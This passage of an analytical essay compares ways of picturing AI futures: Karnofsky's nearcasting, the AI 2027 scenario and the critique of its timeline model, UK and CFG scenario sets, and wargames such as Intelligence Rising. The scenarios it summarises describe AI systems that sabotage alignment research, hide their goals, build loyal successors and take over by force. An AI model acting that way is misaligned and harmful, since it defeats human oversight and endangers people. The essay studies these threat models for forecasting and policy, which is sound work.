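- A few misaligned systems may be able to cause a catastrophe even when aligned ones greatly outnumber them. Karnofsky replies that history offers little evidence of this pattern. Capable people who want to cause mass destruction do turn up occasionally, but they haven't managed anything comparable.

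He considers each objection plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. If each had a 45% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be about a 17% chance that all three were wrong. So he can believe in more than a 10% chance of success without being very confident that any particular objection is wrong. The true chance of success could be lower, because there are other ways to fail, or higher, because an objection can be correct without making catastrophe certain.

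Karnofsky also claims that the burden of proof lies with the pessimists, since a takeover is a fairly specific event. One reader agreed but didn't consider this a strong default, because the inventors of new technologies have rarely foreseen their long-term effects and a good outcome would require people to coordinate much better than usual. This reservation seems fair, since we can infer little about how likely "no takeover" is from the fact that it covers more possibilities than "takeover".

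### Yudkowsky's warning and Soares's disagreement

In 2022, Yudkowsky warned against a habit that nearcasting could encourage. People facing a hopeless situation may assume something comfortable but improbable, such as that alignment will be easy, and then base all their plans on it. Someone who does this once tends to do it again, and each new assumption makes the plan less likely to fit the real world.

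Karnofsky's deployment analysis is open to this criticism. It depends on Magma having a lead, Magma using that lead carefully, IAIA being competent, and the two trusting each other. If each of these four conditions had a 40% chance, given the ones before it, all four would hold less than 3% of the time. Anyone who adopts the strategies as a plan has to account for these probabilities, which the analysis leaves out.

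The warning applies less to "Success without dignity". In that argument, Karnofsky drops most of the assumptions about good conduct, and several of his hopes are alternatives, so only one has to come true. If three independent possibilities each have a 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 49%. But the warning still partly applies, because he needs both early alignment and later deployment to go well.

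Yudkowsky expected managers to behave much as they do in the failure story. If they saw signs that an AI might be planning to kill them, they would continue because the signs weren't certain and competitors were close behind, and the signs would soon disappear. He thought humanity's chances were so close to 0% that ordinary improvements would achieve almost nothing, even if they doubled those chances. On that view, it makes sense to try to gain time and support unusually brilliant researchers in the hope of a surprise. Karnofsky thinks the chances are somewhere in the middle, where better security, modest research and good relations with regulators can all make a difference.

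Soares's objection is harder to answer with general arguments about luck. If human-level ability brings ambitious, misaligned goals, there may never be a safe early generation of AI to help with the next. Karnofsky said he could imagine becoming about 70% confident in Soares's view after a lot more thought. He doubted that most people were in a position to be certain of it, or that they should trust Soares or Yudkowsky to be certain on their behalf.

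## Writing one detailed scenario or a set of contrasting ones

Karnofsky wrote his stories of failure and success to help readers picture what he was arguing about. Other writers use scenarios to work out what might happen. Some follow a single path, asking at each date what would most plausibly come next. Others pick the factors that matter most and are hardest to predict, combine their possible outcomes in different ways, and describe the world each combination would produce.

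### One path, written period by period

*AI 2027* is the best-known example of a single detailed scenario. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that many people had said AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked out in detail what a takeover would look like.

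The story follows OpenBrain, a company that concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026, its models make its algorithmic progress 50% faster. A year later, China steals the weights of its best model, the numbers needed to run a copy, and the race tightens. OpenBrain's systems automate coding and then the rest of AI research, and they develop goals of their own. Staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging alignment research, and a former employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and the AI builds successors loyal to itself, fills the world with robots, and eventually uses a bioweapon on humanity. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, adopts a safer way of developing AI, and ends up with systems that really are aligned.

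The authors also published forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals, timelines and takeoff. They made the computing forecast early and copied it into the story. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely in the story. The takeoff forecast helped them space out the milestones. They did much of the timelines work too late to change the story's dates, so that forecast mainly explains their reasoning. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

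Lifland said he and his co-authors wanted the story to be "as plausible as possible while containing the level of detail that we had". Adding detail makes a story less likely to be true, but it gives readers specific claims to dispute. They wrote what they thought most likely on the largest questions, such as whether the AI is misaligned and how far governments get involved, but knowingly chose other details that were probably wrong. For example, their AI comes to value things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, but any other specific goal would have been unlikely too.

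They wrote the race ending of AI 2027 first. They added a hopeful ending to see what success would require, and because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were. They tried to write a hopeful ending that would still work if aligning the AI took much longer than two or three months, but they couldn't make the geopolitics believable. In the published version, a few months happen to be enough, though the people in charge can't be sure the AI is aligned.

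The main advantage of writing step by step is that an author who includes "a long, safe pause" has to decide who agrees to it, when, and why their rivals go along with it, which a list of possible futures can leave out. But if an author can't write a convincing scene, that is only weak evidence that the event can't happen. The same group later published *Plan A*, in which the United States and China do agree to regulate AI jointly.

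### The dispute over the timeline model

On 19 June 2025, the computational physicist and blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The AI 2027 model was only about 300 lines of code and extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, to estimate when AI would automate coding. Lifland recalled giving a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which every doubling of the horizon takes equally long. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and 10% to growth slower than exponential.

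Much of the critique concerned the superexponential curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, an otherwise friendly response to both sides, calls it weird and unjustified. Its author had already set the curve's probability to about zero when trying out the code. A simplified example shows why the curve is odd. Suppose AI's time horizon takes six months to double the first time, and AI can automate coding once that horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year.

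| Horizon today | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 6 months | Time if each doubling takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11 | 66 months | 41 months |
| 1 minute | 17 | 102 months | 50 months |

On the exponential curve, an AI that starts with a horizon of one minute needs three more years than one that starts with an hour, but on the superexponential curve it needs only nine more months. The superexponential curve's doubling times form a geometric series that sums to 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after five years wherever it starts. Choosing a 10% reduction per doubling therefore largely fixes the forecast date. If each doubling took only 1% less time than the last, the horizon would take 50 years to become infinite. In the online discussion, one of the forecasters conceded that the curve's settings made sense only for a horizon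 like the current one, and that the code handled superexponential growth crudely.

Lifland gives two arguments for a superexponential curve. He expects AI eventually to outperform the best people at tasks of any length, which would make its horizon infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. He also thinks that going from a hundred-year task to a 500-year task takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, because an AI that can already plan and correct itself for a century has little left to learn. Both are reasonable grounds for expecting the horizon to speed up at some point, but they give little basis for estimating when. Lifland called the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's biggest limitations. He still disagrees with the critique's main point, and gives superexponential growth a probability of about 90% in the group's newer model.

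The AI 2027 team gave titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Their full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, rejects most of the criticisms and denies that the model was bad.

titotal seems right that the model couldn't support much confidence in any particular year. This does less damage to the story than it might appear to, because the authors had taken 2027 from Kokotajlo's own median before they built the published model. For the same reason, the model gave the date less support than a reader of the appendices might have assumed. The authors argued that publishing a flawed model at least shows people where an estimate comes from and lets them correct it, which is what happened here.

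### Combining uncertainties

People were writing contrasting scenarios long before the debate about AI. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, used scenarios in the 1950s to think through how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Shell. Shortly before the price shock of 1973, he showed Shell's managers scenarios in which oil became much more expensive. Wack separated what was already bound to happen from what was still uncertain, and based his contrasting scenarios on the uncertainties.

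Planners now call these open questions critical uncertainties. In the simplest version of the method, they choose two, give each two possible outcomes, and write a scenario for each of the four combinations. With more uncertainties there are many more combinations, so planners compare outcomes a few at a time and discard the combinations that don't fit together. This is called morphological analysis.

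The UK government used this procedure in 2023 to write a set of scenarios about AI in 2030. Working with more than 70 experts, officials chose five critical uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the implausible and incoherent ones, and the experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they found most diverse and informative. Because the experts didn't vote on probability, the five scenarios aren't necessarily the most likely futures.

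### The UK scenarios of June 2026

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that set with six critical uncertainties:

- capability, or how fast AI improves and at which tasks it matches people;
- distribution and model access, or how many companies and countries can build the best systems and who can afford to use them;
- security, which covers both whether AI acts as intended and how well criminals and hostile states exploit it;
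- adoption, or how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it;
- labour displacement, or how far AI replaces workers instead of helping them;
- global cooperation.

Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of these. The scale covers only what the officials consider plausible for 2030, so a capability score of 1 still means AI that writes nearly all code and is much more capable than today's.

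| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn 2 for access instead of 3.)

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, AI stocks fall, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones. Businesses and criminals both get cheap AI, and criminals can use it to automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks.

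In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Wages rise and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms replace their staff, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and British unemployment reaches recession levels while the profits go abroad. The set is most useful for comparing these two scenarios, because the comparison shows how much can depend on institutions when the technology is the same, which is hard to show with a single scenario.

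Take-Off resembles *AI 2027*. AI surpasses experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, the United States and China race each other, a memo leaks, and the leading system hides its goals while it gains control of critical systems. But Take-Off mainly describes the situation in 2030, whereas in *AI 2027* a committee meets and votes at a particular moment, so a reader can ask what its members should have known by then.

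The scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government so that officials can use them to test policies. If a scenario already included a retraining programme, a ministry could not use it to find out what the programme would achieve. Leaving out government action makes the scenarios less realistic. In Transformation Economy, only half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones and large protests break out, yet the British government does nothing new. Like Cotra's assumption of weak precautions, this is a baseline and not a forecast of how people would behave. Foreign governments do act, such as when China nationalises its AI industry in Take-Off.

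The five scenarios can overlap. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of all of them, and one could turn into another. Transformation Economy could lead to something like Take-Off if AI completely automated AI research. Even Slow Burn could end in a sudden breakthrough in the 2030s, because companies that can no longer rely on scale would look for new designs. The scenarios can't serve as rows in a probability table like the earlier one combining dates with outcomes, because a single future might fit two rows or none. The office doesn't estimate how likely the scenarios are, and argues that more data or calculation can't resolve uncertainty this deep.

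The set changed a lot in three years. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn because the officials no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1, so it now represents a slowdown. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy. The officials raised its adoption score from 3 to 5 because job losses on that scale would require most firms to use AI. They merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into "AI on a Knife Edge", renamed the result Take-Off and cut its security score from 4 to 1. They also made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, since widespread use of AI does not necessarily cause widespread job losses.

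Augmented Growth is the only scenario with entirely new themes. The officials added it partly to balance the risks with opportunities. That is sensible in a planning tool, but it means the share of pleasant futures in the set is no evidence of how likely such a future is.

### A second set, with the treaties left in

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. It arranges them by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

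CFG began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. It kept nine that seemed fairly independent of one another and turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definite threshold. For example, a "clear front-runner" is a developer at least a year ahead of every competitor. The nine questions have 2^9 = 512 possible sets of answers.

CFG then excluded certain pairs and triplets of answers. It ruled out an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI has automated AI research, because it thought governments would not care enough without the acceleration that automation brings. It also ruled out a clear front-runner combined with an American lead over China of less than a year, unless there is an international agreement. Together with two other exclusions, these rules reduce the 512 combinations to 210. CFG then used grouping and judgment to get to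 about ten, so the method is only partly mechanical.

CFG left out worlds in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered such worlds plausible, but thought the misuse cases mattered more to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. A reader who doesn't know this could conclude from the scenarios that powerful open models always lead to disaster.

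CFG includes the kind of political decisions that the British officials leave out for their own country. One of its nine questions is whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, agree to restrict the most dangerous AI. Readers can therefore see what a treaty might do, but a ministry that wants to test its own treaty proposal would first have to remove the treaty already in the scenario.

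CFG also borrows from the single-path method. It wrote its scenarios year by year, modeling them partly on a story about AI up to 2026 that Kokotajlo had published in 2021. In the Plateau scenario, a company named FrontierAI stakes its future on an enormous training run in 2027. In one ending the run disappoints, AI shares collapse, and people get used to cheap, modest tools. In the other it works, and a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download. By December a research collective has broken that model's safeguards, and criminals use the uncensored versions for a wave of automated hacking. These endings depend on a technical fact that nobody in the story can choose, so they suggest what to prepare for, whereas the endings of *AI 2027* depend on a vote and suggest whom to persuade.

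Neither set comes with probabilities. CFG considered adding them but preferred readers to think about each future and the decisions that lead to it. It asked 20 outside experts, none directly affiliated with industry, to criticise its drafts, and their comments changed the set. For instance, CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Some reviewers argued that it might settle into a long standoff, so CFG wrote an ending for each.

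### How each procedure goes wrong

A single vivid scenario draws readers' attention to its particular events. Readers of *AI 2027* remember one company, one theft and one vote, and may prepare for those while neglecting a world in which five companies are equally advanced or nothing is stolen. *AI 2027* warns that its forecasts are much less certain after 2026, and that AI could plausibly progress up to about five times slower or faster than in the story. At a fifth of the speed, the changes of 2027 would take until the end of 2031, under a different American president and probably with different leading companies. The scenario's two endings don't solve this problem, because both follow from the same events up to the vote.

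A set of scenarios makes it harder to forget the alternatives, but it can still miss the one that happens. The UK's first round of cuts left 13 combinations. If all 13 had been equally likely, the five chosen would have had a 38% chance of including the right one. In the 2026 set, AI reaches the highest capability score only in the world with the lowest scores for security and cooperation, so an official can't use the set to explore what a well-managed arrival of superhuman AI would require. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that law, cost or distrust might keep adoption of very capable AI low, but every scenario in the set with highly capable AI also has high adoption.

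Sets also tend to be vaguer than single scenarios. Readers could easily disagree about whether "AI can automate most tasks that a remote human worker could perform" has come true. *AI 2027* gives China about 12% of the world's AI computing power in 2026, which researchers can compare with the real figure. CFG's thresholds show that a set can be precise, but CFG had to define every threshold before combining them.

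A nearcaster may need only some of the scenarios in a set. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off for its own planning, and treated highly capable AI as given. It then asked how the health system would deploy and govern that AI. This is close to Karnofsky's method, except that the department considered three different worlds instead of one.

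### What the two sides agreed on

Because *AI 2027* made specific claims, critics could say exactly where they disagreed. In the month it appeared, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out nearly the opposite view. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" argued that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take so long to adapt.

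In November 2025, the two groups published a joint piece in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet and would remain a "normal" technology until somebody developed strong AGI. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. Both thought alignment was unsolved, so people should not let AI make important decisions or control critical systems. They wanted companies to be more open about what they were building and governments to become better at tracking it, partly so that no company could go through an intelligence explosion in secret. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI was likely to arrive.

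## Playing a scenario out with people in assigned roles

An author who writes a scenario alone decides what everyone in it does. In his deployment analysis, for instance, Karnofsky chooses what Magma reveals, what IAIA does with the information and whether the two trust each other. A tabletop exercise gives those decisions to different people. Each plays a government, a company or sometimes an AI system, and they decide turn by turn what happens next.

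Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, argues that experts who write about the future of AI tend to predict badly, partly because each sees only part of the subject and misses how developments feed back on one another. He considers workshops and role-play among the most promising ways to do better. Players also have conflicting interests, which an author can easily play down. An author can simply write that Microsoft keeps a treaty it has signed, but whoever plays Microsoft in a game may secretly continue the forbidden research, an example from Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*.

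### An exercise in two turns

The research organisation RAND runs some of the simplest exercises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one exercise, held over two months from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The story began in late 2025 or early 2026. Players assumed that technology and world politics had barely changed except where the scenario specified otherwise, which made the game in effect a nearcast.

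In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a huge cyberattack against vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. The players question the expert, and then the facilitator leads them through their aims, their options and the likely consequences.

The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The players then advise the president again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reassess their first decisions, and some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record everything, and RAND's analysts compare the runs.

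The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so they looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres. All four groups also wanted officials to set up a back channel to China before any such crisis.

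Only one group pointed out that a rogue AI like this would probably have compromised the telecommunications that the response depended on. This is a good reason to repeat an exercise with different people. If each group has a 25% chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one group notices it is 68% with four groups and 94% with ten.

Fifty people took part in the four runs. Seventeen were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. The 119 participants included senior officials, and the players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. According to Rich Girven, RAND had run its nine scenarios a total of 52 times by October 2025. RAND's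 Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

In the Robot Insurgency exercise, all the players are on the same side, and RAND wrote the events of the second turn beforehand, so nothing the players decide in the first can prevent them. This makes the runs easier to compare, but the players never find out how a rival would have responded to their plan.

### Rival teams and a facilitator with dice

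Intelligence Rising, a game that Avin and others developed from an unstructured exercise first tried in 2017, has rival teams. Typically two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and each turn represents two years.

1. The teams negotiate with one another.
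2. Each team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely. It might recruit researchers, bribe a rival's employees or blockade Taiwan. It also divides its research effort among projects on a chart that shows which advances in AI depend on which. It may keep either decision secret.
3. When every team has committed itself, the facilitator works out all the results together. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, hard power and cyber power, which affect its chances, and dice settle many of the uncertain cases.
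4. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, including any harm from new AI products. A score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and often falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

The chart leads up to something close to Karnofsky's transformative AI. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe. If several teams deploy one, each team rolls, and a single unsafe system is enough to cause a bad ending.

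The designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, because they wanted players to take rapid progress seriously. The faster pace also meant that world politics would still look familiar when very powerful AI arrived, which is the simplification nearcasting relies on. To their chagrin, the exaggerated pace was closer to reality than the pace they had expected.

### What happened in 43 games

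Gruetzemacher, Avin and their colleague James Fox ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, then compared their impressions. When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In most games, governments also raced indirectly by backing companies. Players stole AI models or research secrets in many games, and teams that neglected security often discovered near the end that they had lost their lead. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from getting transformative AI first. A few games included the use of nuclear weapons.

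Teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals. A pause before anyone reached AGI often prevented a catastrophe, though the facilitators thought such caution might be unrealistic. No team that was ready to deploy transformative AI delayed because of imminent safety concerns, though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

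Some of these patterns owe a lot to how the game works and who plays it.

| Pattern | What in the game encourages it |
|---|---|
| Governments can't keep up with companies | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments act early |
| Treaties work best with strong verification | The facilitator makes cheating harder if the teams have put more effort into verification |
| No team delays deployment at the end | Teams have victory conditions, and the game is nearly over |
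| China's government takes AI safety at least as seriously as America's | Most players are American or European, and many are less comfortable playing Chinese roles |

The failure to delay is the most striking result, because many of the players already worried about AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to, and five took place at effective altruism conferences. Still, company executives might be more willing to wait than these players were, because they would have much more to lose by deploying a dangerous system. A player who deploys one risks only a bad ending to an afternoon's game, and may never find out what would have happened if they wait.

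Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, analysed it and wrote the paper, and they regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions aren't independent. Only 17 of the games had completed record forms. They also acknowledge that the game gives start-ups only a small role, although small companies were producing much of the most innovative AI.

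### The exercises behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project has continued to run exercises like those that informed *AI 2027*. More than 200 people, including experts and policymakers, have taken part, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. *AI 2027* has only two endings, and *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes the exercise as a way to explore others.

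*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a role-playing game that takes three to four hours. The game begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee and code as well as the company's best engineers. Players take the roles of the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. They are supposed to do what those actors realistically would, given what they know and want. Each turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, decides contested actions, and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain.

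Having a person play the AIs makes the deception that Cotra and Karnofsky worry about much easier for the other players to picture, because that person can lie, bargain, offer to help with safety research and wait for an opportunity. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, players learn from a dice roll whether their system is safe, and in RAND's exercise the rogue AI never communicates. A person playing an AI, however, has to guess how it would think and can't invent plans beyond human ability, so the later turns, in which the AI is supposed to be far more capable than people, are probably the least realistic.

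These exercises can't independently confirm the story in *AI 2027*. Early exercises helped the authors write it, and the Montréal announcement recommends the scenario to players as background reading. If a new group reproduces the theft of the model and the vote on slowing down, the players may be remembering what they read.

### Why the results are not probabilities

Suppose two teams in Intelligence Rising deploy transformative AI, and the facilitator gives each system a 50% chance of being safe. One unsafe system is enough for a bad ending, so 75% of such games end badly. A facilitator who thinks alignment is easier might set the chance at 90%, and then only 19% would end badly, even though the players did the same things. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that facilitators did differ in how they decided whether advanced systems were safe.

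The 43 games also provide less evidence than 43 independent trials would, because the same three people ran them all. If the games were independent, the absence of any delay would suggest that teams like these delay less than about 7% of the time. (At a higher rate, a run of 43 games without a delay would have less than a 5% chance.) But if outcomes under the same facilitator had a correlation of 0.2, an invented but modest figure, the 43 games would carry about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the limit would rise to about 22%. Running more games would only show more precisely how people of this kind behave under these rules.

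RAND has a similar selection problem. It invited officials whose offices dealt with AI or national security and others who had shown an interest in AI policy. These participants may well be the people a president would consult, but they could be quicker than most to accept that a rogue AI is behind an attack.

### Finding options and training judgment

People who run these games can reply that they aren't trying to forecast. Girven describes RAND's aim as "not prediction but preparedness". CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin works, says on its *Intelligence Rising* page that the game's designers wanted to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions.

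This is a good defence when the aim is to find options, since an option only has to turn up once to be useful. The Intelligence Rising facilitators watched losing teams attack and concluded that a state may do this because it expects to lose its independence once a rival has transformative AI. They now think a good outcome will often require an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and undemocratic states. Readers can judge that argument without knowing how many games it came from. The facilitators acknowledge its main difficulty, which is that whoever gets the AI first might break the agreement, and nobody yet knows how to prevent that.

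There is less support for the claim that games train judgment. From conversations during and just after the games, the facilitators got the impression that players became humbler about their plans and more aware of how much cybersecurity matters, and that some changed their beliefs about AI considerably. They said a more rigorous study using surveys and interviews was under way. But a change of belief isn't necessarily an improvement. A game with deliberately fast AI progress will tend to make players expect fast progress, which helps them only if that expectation is right.

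Neither Gruetzemacher and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues compare players with similar people who didn't play. Surveys before and after a game wouldn't show whether the game itself changed people's views, because an afternoon spent reading and arguing about AI might change them just as much. A better test would be to randomly assign officials to play the game or to discuss the same scenario without roles. Some months later, both groups would plan a response to an unfamiliar crisis, and judges who didn't know who had played would rate the plans. Researchers could also count the useful options each group found.

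RAND has said it may rerun the Robot Insurgency scenario with players who can quickly trace the attack, to see how that changes their response. The comparison could help a government decide whether that ability is worth paying for, but it wouldn't show whether playing the game had made anyone better at handling a crisis.

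## Putting probabilities on a detailed story

Playing a game many times doesn't give the probability that its story will come true. The obvious way to estimate that probability is to multiply the probabilities of the steps. In the ten-step story mentioned earlier, if each step is 80% likely given the steps before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance. If each step is 90% likely, the story has a 35% chance. For the story to have a 50% chance, each step must be about 93% likely.

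The condition "given the steps before them" can greatly change the result. Suppose a story has an AI deceive its supervisors and then sabotage their safety research. An analyst might give deception a 15% chance and sabotage a 10% chance overall, but a 60% chance of sabotage if the AI is already deceiving people. The chance of both is then 15% × 60% = 9%, whereas multiplying 15% by 10% would wrongly give 1.5%.

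Multiplying the conditional probabilities of a story's steps gives the probability of that particular story, which is usually lower than the probability of its ending. A critic who does this for one AI takeover story and presents the result as the probability of a takeover has left out every other way a takeover could happen.

### Why detail persuades

Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone, because whenever both happen, each happens. People accept this rule when they hear it but break it when they judge particular cases. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) presented the classic evidence in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* and called the mistake the conjunction fallacy.

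In their best-known problem, students read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They ranked eight statements about her by probability. Of 88 students with no background in statistics, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". So did 85% of 32 doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory. The students seem to have ranked the statements by how well they fitted Linda, and "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller" does.

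A scenario also persuades by giving events a cause. The psychologists asked 115 students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, but 58% chose it. When the age belonged to a different man in the survey, the error rate fell to 29%. Much of the error therefore came from the link between age and heart attacks, which turned the longer statement into a small explanation.

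The same thing happened with forecasts. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Half of them gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half gave an average of 3.1% to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

That July, Tversky and Kahneman asked similar questions of 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that both the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended.

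| Event in 1983 | Without the cause | With the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly flood (students; cause: an earthquake in California) | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Break in US–Soviet relations (forecasters; cause: an invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Fall of 30% in US oil consumption (forecasters; cause: a dramatic rise in oil prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |

(The averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

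The forecasters thought the invasion and the break together were more than three times as likely as the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to ask how likely a break would be if the invasion happened. That probability is fairly high, which raises their estimate for the two events together.

A common objection is that people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and so correctly answer a different question. This may explain some of the answers about Linda, but students made the same error in a bet that never used the word. They could win $25 if a sequence they chose turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can win only if the shorter one does too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose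 the longer one, presumably because it had more green in it.

The experiments don't measure how often people make this mistake in ordinary life, because Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce it. The effect on the Polish question was also large as a ratio, but mentioning the invasion raised the estimated probability by only a third of a percentage point. A vivid story could multiply a reader's estimate of a remote danger and still leave that estimate low.

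Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without explaining how it would happen. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ. Students who also had to explain the imagined result gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it.

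There was no effect on the season record, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on this result. Still, it suggests that a scenario can mislead its author as well as its readers. Someone who has spent a year picturing a takeover in detail will find it very easy to imagine, whatever its actual probability.

### When every path looks likely

An author might hope to avoid this by imagining many futures instead of one. Scenario consultants sell their work to businesses partly as a cure for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the idea for his book *Expert Political Judgment*, for which he collected experts' predictions over almost 20 years.

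In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes how Tetlock asked some of his experts about the possible break-up of Canada, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence. The experts first gave probabilities for the basic outcomes, which added up to 100%. They then gave probabilities for a much larger set of branches, which combined election victories for the separatists, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. These probabilities added up to 158% on average.

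The experts who did worst were those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds. Their probabilities for Canada added up to 209%, although in the rest of his research they had forecast better than hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. Foxes who specialised in the country or subject at hand were the most affected, according to the economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2006). Hedgehogs avoided the mistake because they dismissed the odd possibilities.

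Consultants commonly finish by having people adjust their probabilities until they add up to 100%, but this may not correct the errors in them. In an invented example, an expert first gives Canada an 85% chance of staying together, then considers six ways it might break up and judges each about 12% likely. Her figures total about 157%, and scaling them down proportionally to 100% would lower Canada's chance of staying together to about 54%.

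| | First answer | After considering the paths | Scaled back to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 85% | 85% | 54% |
| Canada breaks up | 15% | 72% | 46% |
| Total | 100% | 157% | 100% |

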